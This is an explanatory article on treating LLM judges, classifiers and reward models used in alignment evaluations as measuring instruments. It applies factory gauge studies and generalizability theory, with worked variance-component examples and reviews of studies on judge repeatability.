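# Validating LLM graders and reward models as measuring instruments

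## Why a grader is a measuring instrument

Alignment evaluations test whether an AI model behaves as its developers and users intend. For example, they test whether it refuses to help with a poisoning, tells people the truth, or stays within the authority someone gave it. The model answers in free text, often pages long, and there is no answer key, so researchers use other models to do much of the scoring. A grader is any model that assigns a score or verdict to another model's output.

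In a factory, a caliper or micrometer reading depends on the part, but also on the tool, the person holding it and how that person uses it. Manufacturers use measurement system analysis to find out how much each of these contributes, and researchers have begun to apply it to graders. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) use it on panels of large language models (LLMs) that vote on which of two answers is better. The paper treats the items, the judges and deliberate changes in the judging conditions as separate sources of variation.

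### Three kinds of grader

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score, compare or classify outputs. In Petri, an open-source toolbox of alignment tests, an "auditor" model simulates a scenario and converses with the model under test, and a judge model then scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic, which launched Petri, has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

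A classifier sorts outputs into fixed categories. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) measures harmlessness with a classifier called Beaver-Dam-7B, which categorises a model's answers to the test questions in the BeaverTails dataset by level of harm. The result is a percentage called the "Safety Score". Despite the name, the paper treats the score as a negative metric and subtracts it when averaging it with helpfulness and honesty.

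Developers train a reward model, usually on human preferences, to score outputs numerically for use in training or selection. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) uses two existing reward models to evaluate responses on the same dataset, one giving a "reward" for helpfulness and the other a "cost" for harmfulness. A lower cost means a safer answer, so the paper flips the sign in its figures, and a cost of −4.71 appears as a harmlessness score of 4.71. A reader who didn't know the sign convention would mistake safer answers for more harmful ones.

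Researchers often choose a grader for its credentials, such as the data it was trained on. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) uses a reward model from the OpenAssistant project to compare four versions of a small language model, and calls the reward model reliable because its training data included judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. This is a fair reason to expect the reward model to be a good instrument, but it doesn't establish how well it performs on the responses being graded.

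### From prompt to published score

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives enough detail to trace a response through to a chart. The process starts with a seed instruction, which describes in ordinary language what the researcher wants to investigate. One group of seeds gives the model under test private information that could exonerate another party. An auditor, either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.1, then plays out the scenario with that model over several turns. This produces a transcript, which has not yet been scored.

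Three graders, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, each score the transcript from 0 to 1 on a list of dimensions, including deception of the user. The rest of the calculation uses only these scores. Anthropic ran 181 seeds with each of two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per target model. Each grader scored every transcript once, giving 1,086 scores per target, and the published chart shows their averages with 95% confidence intervals.

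Suppose the judges gave one transcript 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for deception (the figures are invented). All three read the same text, so the spread comes entirely from the judges. Changing the judge changes only the score, while changing the auditor would also change the target's behaviour. Each judge scored the transcript only once, so the data can show that judges disagree but not whether any of them would give the same score again.

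Anthropic cautions that the scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many of the seeds could plausibly elicit the behaviour. These comparisons still depend on how accurately the grader scores each model.

### What car makers did about gauges

Measurement system analysis developed in car manufacturing, where a car maker and its suppliers need to be able to trust the same measurements. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an association of car companies, issued the first edition of its manual in October 1990. The fourth edition, *Measurement Systems Analysis* (2010), came from a working group under a joint Chrysler, Ford and General Motors task force on supplier quality. Suppliers need the customer's approval to use a method outside the manual.

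The manual uses the statistician Churchill Eisenhart's definition of measurement, which is the assignment of numbers to material things to represent relations among them. A chatbot's reply isn't really a material thing, but the rest of the definition applies. A gauge is any device used to obtain measurements, including go/no-go devices, which only pass or reject a part. In alignment work, a safety classifier is a go/no-go device, and a reward model is closer to a dial because it gives a score on a scale.

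The manual's concept of a measurement system is even more useful. It covers the gauge and the procedures, software, people, surroundings and assumptions that go into a reading. AIAG treats this system as a manufacturing process that produces numbers, so quality control methods apply to it as they do to making pistons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's models, similarly warns that policies, graders, datasets and other details of measurement change over time, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones.

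AIAG also complains that industry traditionally treated measurement as a black box and bought a more expensive gauge wherever a characteristic mattered more. Evaluators have the same habit. For its win rates, *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* keeps an older study's prompts and rubric but replaces the GPT-4 judge with GPT-5.1 on the grounds that it is stronger and more robust. The newer model may well be the better judge, but the only way to find out whether it is a better instrument for this task is to examine its scores.

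The founding equation of the discipline concerns variance, the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean:

**total variance = object variance + measurement variance**

Each score is the object's actual value plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to the actual values, the variance of the scores is the variance of the actual values plus the variance of the errors. With only one score per object, you can't tell how much of the variance comes from each.

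AIAG calculates how gauge error affects a supplier. The capability index of a process is the width of the permitted range divided by six standard deviations, so a higher index means less variation relative to that range. Suppose the customer requires an observed index of 1.33. If the gauge's own index is 2, the process needs an actual index of 1.79 to pass. If the gauge's index is also 1.33, the process can pass only if it has no variation at all.

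### Random and systematic error

Random error scatters readings around the right value, while systematic error, or bias, pushes them in one direction. To illustrate the difference, two imaginary graders score each of four responses twice for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each response has a known reference value.

| Response | Reference value | Grader A, first reading | Grader A, second reading | Grader B, both readings |
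|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

Each of Grader A's readings is one point too high or one point too low. Its first reading gives responses 1 and 2 the same score. The reference values have a variance of 5 and the errors a variance of 1, so Grader A's eight readings have a variance of 6, as the equation requires. The average of the two readings is exactly right for every response. Real errors don't cancel this exactly, but the error in the average does shrink as more readings are added.

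Grader B gives the same score on every repeat, so its measurement variance is zero, but every score is one point too high. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the similar example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which makes it reliable but inaccurate. A hundred more readings from Grader B would neither reduce nor reveal its error, which shows up only when its scores are compared with the reference column.

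The harm a bias does depends on how the grader is used. If a safety team uses Grader B to flag every response that scores 5 or more, it will wrongly flag response 2. If the team wants to compare two models, a constant shift does no harm. Suppose responses 1 and 2 come from model X and the other two from model Y. Y averages four points higher than X in both the reference values and Grader B's scores.

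A hypothetical Grader C scores X's responses correctly but adds a point to every response from Y, perhaps because of Y's style. Its readings are 2, 4, 7 and 9, the gap between the models grows to five points, and repeated readings still agree perfectly. The variance of the readings is 7.25, and an analyst without reference values would attribute all of it to real differences between the responses. The equation fails because the error is related to the object being measured. This kind of error is the most troublesome when ranking models because it looks like a real difference between them.

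Industrial practice separates variability from bias, but sources differ on where stability belongs. *Gauge R & R studies*, an outline in the handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, lists stability under variability, with repeatability and reproducibility, and lists bias separately. AIAG treats stability as a matter of bias because it defines stability as the change in bias over time. The provider of a commercial service may update the grader behind it, so under either classification the practical concern is whether last month's scores and this month's came from the same instrument.

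### The factory terms and their counterparts

| Factory term | On the shop floor | In an alignment evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Part | The workpiece under measurement | A single response or transcript, or a whole evaluated model |
| Gauge | The measuring device | The grader: a model with its prompt, rubric and scale, where it has them |
| Appraiser | The person who uses the gauge | The judge model, prompt wording or rubric, when a study varies it |
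| Trial | One of several readings of the same part under the same conditions | One of several runs of the same grader on the same output |
| Master part | A part with an accepted reference value | A response with a reference label, usually an expert's or an agreed human judgment |
| Tolerance | The range within which a part is acceptable | The cut-off between pass and fail, or the smallest gap between models that would change a decision |

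The appraiser, the person who uses the gauge, is the part of the analogy that fits LLM graders least well. In a factory, the inspector and the micrometer are separate, so an experimenter can give the same micrometer to another inspector. An LLM judge combines the two, because the same model interprets the rubric and produces the score. Three judge models using one rubric resemble three inspectors sharing one tool, but one judge model given three prompts could be treated as either three inspectors or three tools. It matters less which interpretation is used than that the report states it, because a gauge study (an experiment that splits the variation in readings into real differences between objects and measurement error) can only distinguish sources of variation that the experimenter changes.

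It is harder to find an equivalent of the master part for a grader. AIAG calls a part's true value "unknown and unknowable" and instead uses a reference value, linked to a national standard by an unbroken chain of comparisons. Harmfulness has no standard unit to which a reference value could be linked. But the manual also allows a "consensus standard", a reference that the customer and supplier agree on, and a set of expert labels has roughly that status.

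Finally, a factory inspector gets the tolerance from an engineering drawing, but in an evaluation someone has to choose it. Until they do, the industrial limits on acceptable measurement error mean little.

### One response or one model

The entry for "part" in the table has two possible answers, which lead to different studies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats a single response as the part. It uses AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether responses cross safety lines in twelve hazard categories, and examines how scores for each prompt-response pair vary across judges. This tests whether a grader can tell a harmful response from a harmless one, which is what matters to someone who filters outputs one at a time or uses a grader to label data.

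Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, takes the whole evaluated model as the object of measurement. Anand argues that earlier applications of this kind of variance analysis to language models kept the item as the object and so answered a question about annotation quality, when benchmark readers want to know whether one system is better than another. Developers publish comparisons between systems. For instance, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression from Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour in its automated audit, and an improvement over two other models.

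Manufacturing has a similar distinction. AIAG separates product control, which means checking whether a part falls in a given category, from process control, which means checking whether the variation of the process is stable and acceptable. Responses are like parts, and the model is like the process that makes them.

What counts as noise depends on the object being measured. When the Petri scores measure transcripts, the difference between a transcript full of lies and an honest one is signal. When they measure models, that difference is partly noise, because it depends on which scenarios the researchers wrote, and the signal is the difference between models' average scores. Those averages may be very close even when the scores of individual transcripts are far apart. Averaging over hundreds of transcripts reduces the random error in each model's score, but it doesn't correct for a judge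 that consistently favours one model's answers, as Grader C did. Anand's analysis therefore focuses on the interaction between the evaluated system and the judge.

A grader can therefore be good enough to sort responses but too coarse to rank models, so evidence that it sorts responses well doesn't prove that it can rank models. For either use, readers of a published score need to know how much of the measured difference comes from the responses or models and how much from the grader, just as a car maker needs to know how much of the measured difference between parts comes from a supplier's gauge.

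## How a gauge study separates noise from real differences

A gauge study collects several readings of each response in a planned pattern, so that each source of variation affects the readings differently. A harsh judge gives every response a higher harmfulness score, a harmful response gets high scores from every judge, and a random error changes only one reading.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every grader reads every object more than once. A typical factory study has ten parts, three inspectors and three trials, which makes 90 readings. An equivalent study of LLM judges could have ten responses, three judge models and three runs of each judge on each response.

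The objects have to span the range that the grader will score in use. JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026), a help page for a statistics program, recommends sampling parts at random across the entire range of sizes that the process produces. Almost any judge can separate five polite refusals from five detailed recipes for poison and so look precise, but the same judge would look useless on ten nearly identical refusals. When the object is a whole model, the study needs a range of models. Anand used 42 systems (14 models in three prompt configurations each).

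Each judge then scores each response at least twice. If a judge scores a response only once, an analyst can't tell whether an unusual score reflects that judge's consistent reaction to that response or random variation, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains for test-takers and test questions. The Petri scores have this limitation. To avoid it, Anand had each of nine judges score every response three times.

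The readings should come in random order. A tool may wear or warm up during a factory study, and if the inspectors go through the parts in sequence, the drift will look like a difference between parts. A judge model can drift too, because its provider may update it during the study. Shuffling the calls spreads any such change over all the responses and judges.

The readings should also be blind, because an inspector who remembers that part 4 measured 0.52 is likely to find 0.52 again. This is easy to arrange with an LLM judge, which normally carries nothing over between separate calls. The researcher only has to start a fresh conversation for each reading and leave out the earlier scores and the name of the model that wrote the response. Putting all ten responses into one prompt would save money, but each score could then depend on the responses and scores before it.

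Finally, each repeat has to be a new reading from the judge. Anand sent requests to the judge models through a gateway, an intermediary service that stored earlier replies. For 99.8% of the repeated readings, the gateway returned a byte-for-byte copy of the first one, so the judges appeared perfectly consistent. Anand caught the fault because the study logged an identifier for each reply. In the same study, some reasoning models returned empty answers because their token budget, the cap on how much they could write, was only large enough for a score. Those judges would have been missing from the data but still listed in the study design. Neither fault produces an error message, so it's worth checking the raw replies before analysing any scores.

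### The model

The analysis treats each score as a sum of five parts:

**score = μ + R + J + RJ + E**

Here μ is the average of all the scores, and the other terms are departures from it.

- R is the response effect: how far this response's score would lie from the average if every possible judge read it many times.
- J is the judge effect, the overall harshness or leniency of one judge across all responses.
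- RJ is the interaction, one judge's particular reaction to one response. A judge might treat any medical advice as risky, or go easy on text that resembles its own. The reaction comes back every time that judge reads that response.
- E is the repeat error, which changes from one run to the next. An LLM judge produces it because the model picks its words partly at random.

Suppose the average score is 5.0 and a judge gives one response 6.6. The response might be 1.6 points more harmful than average, and the judge 0.2 points harsher than average. This judge might also be 0.5 points more lenient than usual on this kind of response, and the run might have come out 0.3 points too high. Together, these give 5.0 + 1.6 + 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 6.6. An analyst can't recover these parts from one score, but with enough scores can estimate how much each part typically varies.

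This is a random-effects model, which means that it treats the responses and judges as random draws from larger populations. The analyst cares about the variance of each effect more than about its value for a particular judge. If the effects are unrelated to each other, their variances add up:

**total variance = V(R) + V(J) + V(RJ) + V(E)**

Each term on the right is a variance component. The last three add up to the measurement variance. In JMP's terms, V(E) is repeatability and V(J) + V(RJ) is reproducibility.

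V(R) also includes any bias that all the judges share, such as a tendency to mark long answers as safer, because a gauge study can detect only disagreement.

The researcher decides whether to treat the judges as random draws or as a fixed panel. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) treats a panel of five judges as fixed. Each judge has a constant offset from the panel's average, and the offsets sum to zero. If all five judges score everything, the offsets cancel completely, whereas in the random-effects model averaging five judges would only cut the judge variance to a fifth. The fixed version suits a laboratory that always uses the same panel and wants to know that panel's average score. A researcher whose conclusions should also hold for judges outside the study needs the random version and has to accept its larger error.

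### A worked example

Suppose a safety team runs the standard design with 10 responses, 3 judges and 3 repeats, scoring harmfulness from 0 to 10. The numbers in this example are invented.

Analysis of variance, a standard statistical technique, summarizes the 90 scores in four mean squares. The mean square for responses is the variance of the ten response averages, multiplied by nine because each average covers nine scores. The mean square for judges is the variance of the three judge averages, multiplied by 30 for the same reason. For the interaction, the team averages the three scores for each of the 30 pairings of a judge and a response, then subtracts the effects of the judge and the response. The mean square for the interaction is based on the variation that remains. The mean square for repeats is the average variance among the three scores within a pairing.

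| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected value of the mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 9 | 23.85 | V(E) + 3V(RJ) + 9V(R) |
| Judges | 2 | 2.40 | V(E) + 3V(RJ) + 30V(J) |
| Interaction | 18 | 0.90 | V(E) + 3V(RJ) |
| Repeats | 60 | 0.15 | V(E) |

The degrees of freedom are the number of independent comparisons behind each mean square. In the last column, 3 is the number of repeats, 9 is judges times repeats, and 30 is responses times repeats. To find the components, the team sets each mean square equal to its expected value and works upwards from the bottom row:

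- V(E) = 0.15
- V(RJ) = (0.90 − 0.15) / 3 = 0.25
- V(J) = (2.40 − 0.90) / 30 = 0.05
- V(R) = (23.85 − 0.90) / 9 = 2.55

The subtraction is necessary because averages still contain noise. The ten response averages have a variance of 23.85 / 9, or 2.65, which is 0.10 more than V(R). The extra 0.10 is a third of the interaction variance (0.083), because each average covers three judges, plus a ninth of the repeat variance (0.017), because each average covers nine readings. The judge effect adds nothing, because the same three judges scored every response and so shifted all ten averages equally. When a component is close to zero, the subtraction can give a negative estimate by chance, and analysts then usually set the estimate to zero.

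The four components sum to 3.00, of which 0.45 is measurement variance. Three common summaries follow.

Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from the responses: 2.55 / 3.00 = 0.85.

Percent study variation compares standard deviations, which are the square roots of variances. The standard deviation is √0.45 = 0.67 for measurement error and √3.00 = 1.73 for all the readings, so percent study variation is 38.7%. This is above the 30% that factories usually treat as the limit. The 38.7% describes the same data as the reliability of 0.85, although it looks much worse, because the square of 0.387 is 0.15, the share of variance due to measurement. Percentages of standard deviation don't add up to 100. Here the responses account for 92.2% and measurement error for 38.7%.

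The number of distinct categories is 1.41 × √(2.55 / 0.45) = 3.36, which rounds down to 3. Roughly speaking, one reading can sort these responses only into low, middle and high harmfulness.

The team can also use the components to decide what to improve. V(J) is only 0.05, so the three judges are about equally harsh on average, and adjusting their scores to a common average would remove only a ninth of the measurement variance. More than half of that variance is interaction, so the judges mainly disagree about which responses are the harmful ones. A clearer rubric might reduce this disagreement, and reading the responses on which the judges differ most would be a good way to find out what it should say.

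These summaries depend on the responses as well as on the judges. Suppose the team repeats the study with responses that have half the spread, so that V(R) falls to 0.64, a quarter of its earlier value. If the judges behave as before, the measurement variance is still 0.45, but reliability drops from 0.85 to 0.59 and percent study variation rises to 64.3%. A grader that is reliable on varied chatbot replies may therefore be unreliable on replies from two well-trained models that both behave properly most of the time.

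### Decision studies

Once the team has the components, it can work out how other designs would perform without collecting more data. A projection of this kind is a decision study. If k judges each read a response m times and the team averages the scores, then:

**measurement variance = V(J)/k + V(RJ)/k + V(E)/(km)**

| Design | Readings per response | Measurement variance | Percent study variation | Distinct categories | Reliability |
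|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, once | 1 | 0.45 | 38.7 | 3 | 0.85 |
| One judge, three times | 3 | 0.35 | 34.7 | 3 | 0.88 |
| One judge, unlimited times | unlimited | 0.30 | 32.4 | 4 | 0.89 |
| Two judges, once each | 2 | 0.225 | 28.5 | 4 | 0.92 |
| Three judges, once each | 3 | 0.15 | 23.6 | 5 | 0.94 |
| Three judges, three times each | 9 | 0.117 | 20.9 | 6 | 0.96 |

With three readings per response, asking three judges once each reduces percent study variation much more than asking one judge three times, for the same number of calls. Using three judges lowers it from 38.7 to 23.6 and raises the number of categories from 3 to 5, while repeating one judge lowers it only to 34.7.

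Repeats average out only the part of the error that changes between runs. A judge with a blind spot for a certain kind of response has it on every run. Three repeats cut the random error variance, V(E), from 0.15 to 0.05 and leave the other 0.30 unchanged. Each new judge has its own harshness, peculiarities and random error, so averaging three judges cuts all three components to a third. In this example, two judges scoring each response once have a total error variance of 0.225, compared with about 0.30 for one judge scoring each response a million times.

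If V(E) were instead 0.30 and the other two components of measurement variance were close to zero, three runs of one judge would be about as good as three judges, and easier to organise.

Variance components in real data can be more uneven than those in the invented example. Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and had the same five models judge the answers from 1 to 10. For GPT-5.2's answers, they estimated a variance of 0.634 between questions, 0.076 between repeated answers to the same question, 0.339 between judges, and 0.564 for everything left over. If one judge scores one answer to each question, the average over 80 questions has a variance of (0.634 + 0.076 + 0.564) / 80 + 0.339, or 0.355. Nearly all of it comes from the choice of judge. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one would lower the variance only to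 0.348.

That calculation somewhat overstates the problem for comparisons, because a judge's constant harshness cancels out when it scores both models. A better test is how often the ranking changes. Zhu and colleagues drew thousands of subsets of their scores, each with five judge calls per question, and checked whether the top model matched the full panel's choice. It differed in 51% of the draws when one judge did all the scoring, and in 27% when all five judges scored the same single answer to each question. The figure fell to 20% when each question had five answers, each scored by a different judge. This last design needs no more judge calls, but the model under test has to produce more answers.

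The variances in these draws closely matched those the formulas predicted. This is good evidence for the algebra, but weaker evidence about how well the projections would hold for unfamiliar judges, because the draws came from the same scores used to estimate the components.

When whole models are the objects, the formula needs a term for the test items as well. Anand writes the error in a comparison of systems as:

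**V(system × item)/items + V(system × judge)/judges + V(system × item × judge)/(items × judges) + V(E)/(items × judges × repeats)**

The second term doesn't depend on the number of items, so a longer benchmark can't reduce it. Anand projected that on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday instructions, a single judge would need 153 items to match two judges with 30. The variance components used in this projection came from a nine-judge panel that included a deliberately weak judge, which probably exaggerates the benefit of adding a second judge.

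### The same algebra under other names

Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and Nageswari Rajaratnam developed much the same method for educational testing, where exam boards need to know how much of a pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, and how much on the question and the examiner. Their method is called generalizability theory. According to *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory* (Brennan, 2021), they largely completed its essentials in technical reports of 1960 and 1961, building on earlier work by the statistician Ronald Fisher and others.

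In this tradition, the experiment that estimates the components is called a G study, and the projection is called a D study. The conditions that vary, such as examiners and questions, are called facets. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) estimated the components from scores that two human and seven AI raters gave to the essays of 30 people, then used those components in a series of D studies.

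Brennan (2025) argues in *Generalizability Theory* that the theory has a conceptual framework of its own, beyond analysis of variance. The framework includes a "universe of admissible observations", the conditions an investigator would accept as interchangeable in the G study, and a "universe of generalization", the conditions to which the conclusions should extend. Stating the universe is useful in studies of LLM judges because it makes the limits of the results obvious. For example, a team that studies three large commercial models as judges can't project how a small open-weight model would do.

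NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of slides from the US council on educational measurement, also distinguishes relative error from absolute error. Relative error includes only variance that can change the order of the objects. When one judge scores all ten responses, its overall harshness doesn't change their order, so V(J) is left out. The reliability for ranking, called the generalizability coefficient, is then 2.55 / 2.95 = 0.86. Absolute error also includes V(J), which gives an index of dependability of 2.55 / 3.00 = 0.85. A team that flags responses above a cut-off, as in the Grader B example, needs this index.

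The two coefficients are almost equal here because V(J) is small. If V(J) were 1.00, the ranking coefficient would still be 0.86, but the absolute coefficient would fall to 2.55 / 3.95 = 0.65. Readers who want to use a cut-off could therefore miss a serious problem if a paper reports only the ranking coefficient.

Psychologists and doctors more often report an intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between two readings of the same object. If two different judges each read a response once, their scores share only the response effect, so their covariance is V(R) = 2.55. Dividing by the total variance of 3.00 gives 0.85 again. The coefficient has several versions. The one for "absolute agreement" matches the index of dependability, and the one for "consistency" leaves out V(J) and gives 0.86. When a paper on LLM judges reports an intraclass correlation, readers should check which version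 it is and whether it applies to a single reading or to an average of several.

Anyone who has the absolute version can convert it into the factory's figure:

**percent study variation = 100 × √(1 − reliability)**

A reliability of 0.90, which most psychologists would consider excellent, corresponds to a percent study variation of 31.6%. A grader would need a reliability of 0.99 to reduce that to 10%.

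### Assumptions, and the trouble with ten objects

The method assumes that scores are continuous and evenly spaced, so that going from 2 to 3 means as much as going from 8 to 9. LLM judges mostly give whole numbers, and nobody has shown that their steps are equal. Stanford AIMS Lab considers treating such scores as continuous usually defensible if the scale has at least five roughly evenly spaced points. The stricter alternative is a threshold model, which estimates each judge's cutoffs between one score and the next. Pass-or-fail verdicts need separate methods.

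Scores that cluster at the end of the scale cause a related difficulty. In the MT-Bench data of Zhu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash as a judge gave three of the five models averages between 9.6 and 9.9 out of 10. A score already at 10 can't go higher on the next run, so repeat error shrinks near the top. The statistical model uses a single V(E) for all responses, which will then be too large for the best answers and too small for mediocre ones.

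Readings also have to be independent. If they aren't, as with the stored replies in Anand's study, V(E) comes out too low and the grader looks better than it is.

The number of objects and graders deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the variance components are only estimates. Minitab, a maker of statistics software, warns that a gauge study of the usual size may not estimate them precisely. SAS's *The VARCOMP Procedure*, a software manual page, has a real example the same size as the invented one, in which three operators each measured the thermal performance of ten modules three times. The operator component was estimated at 0.56, with 95% confidence limits of 0.07 and 25.8. Measurement accounted for an estimated 3.6% of the variance, with limits of 0.9% and 37%. As percent study variation, the estimate is 19%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to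 61%.

The same kind of calculation for the invented example gives limits of about 0.11 and 0.22 for V(E), a reasonably tight range because it is based on 60 degrees of freedom. The limits for V(R) are roughly 1.15 and 8.7. For V(J) they are zero and about 3.1, a wide range because three judges provide only two degrees of freedom. If V(J) were 3.1 and the other components were right, reliability would be 0.42 instead of 0.85. The comparison between designs in the table above is therefore a best guess, and its second digits are too uncertain to quote.

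A larger study improves some estimates more than others. With 42 systems and about 350,000 judgments, Anand could estimate the smallest detectable gap between systems to within about 7%, because that gap depends only on the error components. But the interval for the variance between systems was still wider than the estimate itself. Reliability depends on that variance, so Anand gives the error in score points as the main result and reports reliability as a range.

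A team with a fixed budget therefore has reason to use fewer repeats and more judges. Nine responses, five judges and two repeats also make 90 readings, and two repeats are still enough to separate the interaction from the repeat error. The degrees of freedom for judges rise from two to four, which lowers the upper confidence limit on the judges' mean square from about 40 times the estimate to about 8 times.

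## Repeatability and stability: the same grader reading the same output again

Repeatability is how closely a grader's readings agree when it reads the same output several times under the same conditions. Stability is whether the grader still gives the same readings on another day, or after its provider has updated the service. A factory tests repeatability by measuring a part several times in a row, and stability by measuring the same master part every week or so.

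A grader whose verdicts vary within an hour will also vary from one day to the next, so a stability test needs a same-day comparison. Suppose a judge reverses 20 of 100 verdicts when asked again the next day. If it also reverses 20 when asked again within the hour, it has a repeatability problem, and the extra time made no difference. If it reverses only 2 within the hour, something changed overnight. Few readers of a published score could make this comparison. When Anand audited papers that use LLM judges to compare systems, only about one in five stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once.

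### Where the variation comes from

An LLM judge writes its verdict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how randomly the software picks one. At a temperature of 1, a judge that gives "unsafe" a probability of 70% and "safe" 30% will answer "safe" in about three runs out of ten. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, so one random choice early on can lead to a different argument and conclusion. A classifier or reward model that calculates its score directly has no such random step.

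Even at a temperature of zero, a judge can give different outputs for the same input, because the token probabilities can change slightly between runs. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with load, affects the order of the sums. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which considers this varying load the main reason why nearly all LLM services are nondeterministic. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the judge picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token. An evaluator can't see the other customers' requests, so the effect looks random.

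The service can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic tells developers that a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed for a given model ID. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour.

The grader can change more when the model name is an alias. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, a documentation page from 2025, lists short names that point to the newest version of a model. The company typically pointed them to a new version within a week of its release. If an evaluation called its judge by one of these names, the judge would change to a different model without any error message. For more recent models, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, a name without a date is a fixed version, so you can only tell whether a name is an alias by checking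 the provider's documentation.

### How often judges contradict themselves

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same prompts and settings. On the SummaC benchmark, the judges decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. On MT-Bench, they chose the better of two conversations or declared a tie.

The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when one label is much more common than the other. Two graders that label outputs at random, each calling 95% of them safe, will agree on 90.5% of them. Researchers commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8.

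None of the judges reached that level on either benchmark. On SummaC, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, the figures were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, and even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the examples. Repeatability also depended on which quality the judges were rating. When they rated summaries from 1 to 5 on a third benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 repeated their ratings for coherence fairly well, but all three judges were inconsistent on fluency. A judge's repeatability on one rubric is therefore a poor guide to its repeatability on another.

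Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used fewer items and many more repeats. For each of 29 tasks, two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared a pair of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1. The flip rate for a task is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because the inconsistency was concentrated in about half the tasks. The highest was 56%, which is possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

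The flip rate understates how often two runs disagree. If a judge's verdicts on a task split 80 to 20, the flip rate is 20%, but two new runs will disagree 32% of the time.

To find out how many repeats are enough, Yagubyan drew random subsets of the verdicts and checked whether the majority in each subset matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time. Three verdicts were enough to reach 90%, and 11 to reach 95%. On the 15 least consistent tasks, reaching 90% took 15 verdicts. The judge's majority verdict may itself be wrong, so 11 repeats make a verdict reproducible but no more likely to be right than that majority.

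Two features of the design probably make these judges look worse than they would in ordinary use. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, and both sets of answers averaged between 9 and 10 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately. The study also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so the flip rate combines repeat noise with the effect of order. Even a perfectly repeatable judge could therefore have a flip rate of about 50%. This would happen if flips are counted by answer and the judge always picks whichever comes first, or if flips are counted by position and the judge always picks the same answer.

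The shuffling also makes the results at temperature zero hard to interpret, so a study of repeatability alone has to keep the order fixed. At temperature zero, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to numerical differences on the server. But one task still had a flip rate of 50%, which a fixed preference combined with a shuffled order would explain equally well.

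Repeat noise matters less when the score is a model's average over many outputs. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 models on tasks from German public administration, with GPT-4o Mini as the judge. The judge scored samples of 200 outputs ten times on each of four metrics, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed (the starting number for a program's random choices). The scores still varied between runs, but the 95% confidence intervals for the average score were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. By comparison, the models' overall scores for summarisation ranged from 0.46 to 0.78.

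Noise of that size can reverse the order of models with adjacent ranks, but it can't make a weak model look like a strong one. The overall scores of the 39 models span a range of 0.32, so the average gap between adjacent ranks is only 0.008. Comparing the noise with this gap is approximate, because the overall scores also include metrics that don't use a judge. Dalerci and colleagues therefore recommend reading the rankings as broad tiers.

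The same arithmetic explains why researchers give conflicting advice about repeats. In Yagubyan's data, a single score had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points out of 10 across repeats, larger than the typical gap between the two answers. Averaging over 80 questions reduces it to 0.07. Anand, who compares whole systems, found that at every budget examined it was best to run each item once and spend the money saved on more items and judges. Yagubyan recommends at least ten trials, which is sensible for a team that acts on individual verdicts, for example by blocking single responses.

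### Two preregistered tests that a judge failed

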